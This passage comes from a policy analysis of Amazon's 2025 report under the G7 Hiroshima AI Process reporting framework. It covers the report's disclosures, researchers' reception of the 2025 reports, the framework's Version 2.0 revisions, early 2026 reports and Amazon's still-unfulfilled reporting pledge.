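| Nova Sonic | Speech | Yes | None reported |
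| Titan Image Generator | Images | Yes | Yes |
| Nova Premier | Text | No | None reported |

Amazon's report understates its work on video by omitting that Reel 1.1 attaches Content Credentials, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025) had described in July. The report does mention plans to add these credentials to a video-processing service for broadcasters and news organisations, which would help authenticate footage whether or not AI was involved. Amazon gives no error rates for any of its watermarks, so readers cannot tell how often detection fails or how well the marks survive editing.

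Canvas had an end-of-life date of 30 September 2026, according to AWS's technical page *Nova Canvas*, so some of these details are now mainly of historical interest.

### Research funding

Amazon gives several sums and totals in section 6 of the questionnaire:

- **Fairness:** a three-year, $20 million programme, funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation, supported 70 academics at more than 40 institutions and led to 283 publications.
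- **Safety testing:** Amazon committed $5 million in computing credits to a research consortium run by NIST.
- **Alignment:** Amazon committed £5 million to a project led by the UK AI Security Institute on making AI systems behave predictably and in line with human values.
- **Research awards:** a dedicated track on fairness in AI has about $1 million.
- **Universities:** 14 research hubs have funded more than 120 projects and 65 PhD fellowships since 2021.

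These are real contributions, but the figures are hard to add up. Amazon calls the fairness programme "jointly funded" in one answer and "a $20 million investment" in another, and does not give its own share. It does not specify whether the £5 million is cash or computing credits, which probably cost Amazon less than their face value. It also does not say how many of the university projects concern AI safety. The most important omission is Amazon's spending on its own safety research, which readers would need to compare safety spending with the rest of its AI budget.

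### Environmental and social programmes

The last five pages of the report are mostly about environmental and social programmes. Amazon says its liquid cooling cuts the energy used for mechanical cooling by up to 46% at peak times, and it commits to returning more water to communities by 2030 than its data centres use. It also promises free AI training for 2 million people by 2025 and supports a help desk in Kenya that has reached 1.5 million mothers. Other examples include automated farms in the Netherlands and grants for charities.

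The questionnaire invites such examples, but very little of this material concerns the safety of Nova. The main exceptions are courses on responsible AI and work with the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human to reduce the risk of child exploitation through generative AI. Question 6(d) also covers socio-economic risks from AI, but Amazon's answer is mainly about energy, water and grants, and does not mention job losses.

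The main environmental measure is a power usage effectiveness of 1.15, compared with an industry average of 1.25. This ratio is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so a lower figure means less overhead. It does not show Amazon's total energy use, which can rise while the ratio improves. Stanford CRFM found that Amazon had not disclosed the energy use, carbon emissions or water use from training Nova Premier.

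## How the 2025 reports were received and the framework revised

No published commentary appears to focus on Amazon's report alone. Researchers have studied the 2025 reports as a group, but most of that work came too early to include Amazon's. The OECD's analysis covered the 20 submissions available by September 2025, and a University of Tokyo team interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. Only a Brookings study from January 2026 included Amazon's report.

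### What participants told researchers

For the OECD, Perset and Fialho Esposito compared practices across the seven sections of the questionnaire. According to the OECD's summary, larger technology firms paid more attention to systemic risks and used more advanced methods to evaluate them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them.

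Amazon would have fitted this description well. It has thresholds, gives business customers more detail than it publishes, and is further along than most in using watermarks.

The OECD (2025) announced in its press release on the paper that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. This overstated the evidence, because the unchecked submissions showed only that developers reported taking such steps.

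The Tokyo researchers presented their results in *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's site. They had spoken mainly to Japanese companies, along with four American ones, and then held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. The companies had written for different readers: international bodies, regulators, business clients, the general public and their own employees. Some were unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, or whether to write as a developer or a deployer.

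Participants told both groups of researchers that the work had been useful internally. Those who spoke to the OECD said it had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the companies interviewed in Tokyo valued this coordination as much as the published report. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications highlights these benefits on its page about the process, *Reporting Framework*. The claim is plausible, but it is based on the accounts of organisations that had chosen to take part, and neither group of researchers measured the effect.

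Participants were much less keen on rankings. When the researchers showed a draft scoring system at the Tokyo meeting, several people objected strongly. They feared that simple rankings would discourage participation and lead companies to write their reports to score well. The OECD's summary adds that a ranking could penalise honesty. This concern has some merit, because a company that admits to having no programme against insider threats could lose points to one that writes vaguely about security. But the objectors would have been ranked themselves, and outsiders already grade these companies. SaferAI has scored Amazon's safety framework, and Stanford CRFM has scored its transparency.

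### The Brookings study and Amazon's answers

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of the 25 reports from 2025, including Amazon's. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the questionnaire, worked for developers and deployers, or represented civil society. This gave them a wider range of views than the two earlier studies, which drew only on participants. About half of survey respondents knew of the questionnaire but not in detail. Actual awareness is probably lower, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels on related topics.

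Amazon donates to Brookings, and one of the ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to a policy job at AWS by the time the study appeared. The authors state that no donation influenced their findings. They do not discuss Amazon's answers individually, but most of their findings are easy to check against its report.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one, which Bogen and colleagues do not name, took a more model-specific approach. Amazon focused on Nova and added examples from its other businesses, so it could be that organisation or one of the ten.

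A third of the organisations used links extensively, some to add detail to an answer and others to replace it. Amazon did both. Its account of how Nova handles a prompt can be understood without the links, but its answers on security and training data depend on them. Bogen and colleagues also warn that linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it hard to track a company's practices over time. Amazon has now wound down most Nova models, so readers depend on it to keep the old service cards online.

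About a third of the reports relied on references to the organisation's own earlier answers. Amazon did this on an important question, the one about metrics and their caveats.

Organisations described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Amazon also described its testing but gave its scores for Nova Premier only in a linked paper.

Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Amazon's report distinguishes the two in places, for example with its plans for Content Credentials. Bogen and colleagues also wanted reports to specify who had audited which parts, when, and with what results. Amazon's report names its reviewers but does not give the other details.

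Bogen and colleagues noticed that developers of the most advanced models sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies, despite facing the most scrutiny and having the most staff to write a detailed report. They instead chose to "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems". This fairly describes much of Amazon's report. However, the linked documents contain far more than most companies would put in a questionnaire, and the Premier evaluation includes findings that reflect badly on the model.

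The questionnaire was also partly to blame, because many of its questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which made it easy to give a general reply. For example, Amazon answered only "yes" on the use of incident reports, which was all the form required.

### The case for flexible reporting

Business groups and many participants want reporting to stay voluntary and flexible. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, welcomed a common format for sharing information "at the discretion of individual organizations". It also hoped shared expectations would make it easier for companies to work under different countries' rules. Salesforce made a more commercial argument on the OECD's blog, in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

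Flexibility makes practical sense because the participants vary widely. The 24 organisations in the Brookings study ranged from Microsoft to three firms with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. With a rigid form, such participants would have had to give meaningless answers or been kept out. The Tokyo researchers made much the same point.

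However, the commercial argument works only if readers can tell good practices from poor ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company has less reason to publish a careful report if outsiders cannot see that its practices are better than a competitor's. Companies with weak practices may be content with this. The case for flexibility is also much stronger for a firm of eight people than for Amazon, which has specialist safety, security and legal teams and had already written most of the relevant documents.

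Much of the conflict goes away if different kinds of organisations answer different questions. Participants had asked the OECD for this, and Bogen and colleagues recommended it, along with more structured questions, some quantitative measures and examples of good answers.

### What Version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions instead of 39. It may not be shorter, since most questions have follow-ups.

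Organisations first choose one or more roles: model developer, application developer or deployer. Labels then show which questions the OECD recommends for each role. For instance, a small firm that uses someone else's model can skip the question about training data. As both a developer and a deployer, Amazon would have reason to answer almost every question.

Many questions now combine tick-boxes with a written description, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice and notice omissions more easily. Only some of the new questions would have led Amazon to disclose more in 2025.

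| Amazon's 2025 answer | Version 2.0 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses standards "as helpful" but names none | Lists standards to tick and requires a description | Amazon would have to be specific |
| "Yes" to using incident reports | Asks how the reports lead to corrective action | Amazon would have to explain |
| Two general sentences on security | Has four sets of tick-boxes and requires a description | More detail on most points |
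| No interval for security reviews | Has a box for reviewing measures "regularly" | The gap could remain |
| No test scores with its answer on metrics | Asks for links to published summaries of results | The scores could stay in other documents |
| No explanation of how rights holders can opt out of training | Has a box for respecting opt-out signals such as robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to web crawlers | Readers would learn that a policy exists, but not how to use it |

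The row on security reviews is worse than before, because an organisation can now tick a box without saying how often it carries them out. A separate question does cover how often the organisation reviews its risk management in general.

Other wording is softer too. In the question about research to minimise socio-economic and environmental "risks" from AI, Version 2.0 replaces "risks" with "considerations". In the question on safety research, it replaces "bias and disinformation" and "fairness" with "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity". The copyright section lists safeguards for lawful use of data, but two options describe training as "non-consumptive" or data preparation as "transformative", which sound more like arguments a developer's lawyers might make in court than protections for authors.

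The new questions on decisions are a clear improvement. Organisations must describe who can approve a deployment, what evidence that person needs, and what safeguards must be in place. They also indicate whether the board of directors oversees AI risk, on which SaferAI had given Amazon's framework a score of zero. Another question covers independent red teaming and whether any government AI safety institute took part.

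Version 2.0 also covers AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, for example by using software tools. Organisations that build or deploy agents indicate whether they limit what the agents can do, require human approval for sensitive actions, and monitor and log the agents' behaviour. They can also select "Not currently implemented". Another box covers risks from interactions between several agents, which Amazon had already studied in simulations with Nova Premier.

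The OECD changed much less on numbers and verification. Organisations can name the tools and metrics they use, but the form has no field for the results. The only sum of money in the form is an optional estimate of the organisation's annual compliance costs. The OECD does not request the date or findings of an outside audit, and it still publishes reports without checking them.

### What is still missing

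In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100, to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. A language model did the first round of coding, and people checked every classification.

They found that 32% of the 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want. Companies almost never mentioned some of the risks that experts considered most severe, such as dangerous capabilities and developers racing each other at the expense of safety.

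A company can acknowledge a risk in its report without doing anything about it, and it may also manage risks that the report leaves out. Even so, Saeri and colleagues show what readers cannot easily learn from the G7 reports. They describe the G7 scheme as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others suited to their sector and role, and match each risk with the measures that address it.

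The opening question in version 2.0 is about how an organisation classifies risks, and the tick-boxes cover methods, such as keeping an internal list or consulting outsiders. Organisations may give examples of severe risks from their own systems but do not have to. Amazon has three dangerous capability thresholds, so it could tick the box for them without mentioning risks they do not cover, such as persuasion or loss of control.

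Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with the early years of climate reporting, when companies chose what to publish and in what format. Common standards came later, and some governments then made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the UK required them to publish the figures. The comparison is encouraging, but emissions have an agreed unit, whereas AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure most of the risks they report.

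### The first reports under Version 2.0

The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026 and has begun to publish results in a series of blog posts. The first post, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), introduces the new reports. The second, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), gives figures on agents:

- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents.
- 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks.
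- 16 describe how they include agents in risk management across a system's lifecycle.
- 8 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach.

The figure of 20 probably comes from a tick-box, since the wording nearly matches a questionnaire option. If so, the drop from 20 to 8 is a reason to be cautious about relying on ticks alone. It also shows an advantage of the new format, which lets readers compare the boxes with the descriptions.

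The mix of participants also changed. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no participants in 2025. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round returned, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce.

### Amazon's 2026 pledge

When the OECD launched Version 2.0, Amazon was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under it. Amazon had not done so by 30 November 2026, according to the OECD's list, which by then had 35 reports from 2026, including four from November.

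In a saved copy of the list from that date, one American entry from 2026 has no name. It is probably Google's. An entry from April 2025 is also unnamed, and it must be Google's because every other participant in that round is named. The copy of the pledge list is also missing a name where Google would come alphabetically. Amazon's name appears in both lists.

Fewer than half of the organisations on the pledge list had reported by the end of November. Amazon was among those that had not, along with Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September, but the pledge had no binding date, so it would be fairest to call Amazon's pledge unfulfilled rather than broken.

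The status of the 12-month rule is also unclear. The OECD's page about the trial version, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, still included the rule and the possibility of delisting, even though the OECD only invited annual updates at the launch. By the end of November, Amazon's report was more than a year old and still on the list. Older reports that had not been replaced were also still listed, including one from the Israeli company AI21 dated March 2025. This suggests that the OECD is not enforcing the rule strictly.

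Amazon can still be included in the OECD's next analysis, which will now cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027. It took almost nine months to fulfil its first pledge, from February to the end of October 2025. At the same pace, its second report would arrive in late February 2027, about five weeks after the deadline.
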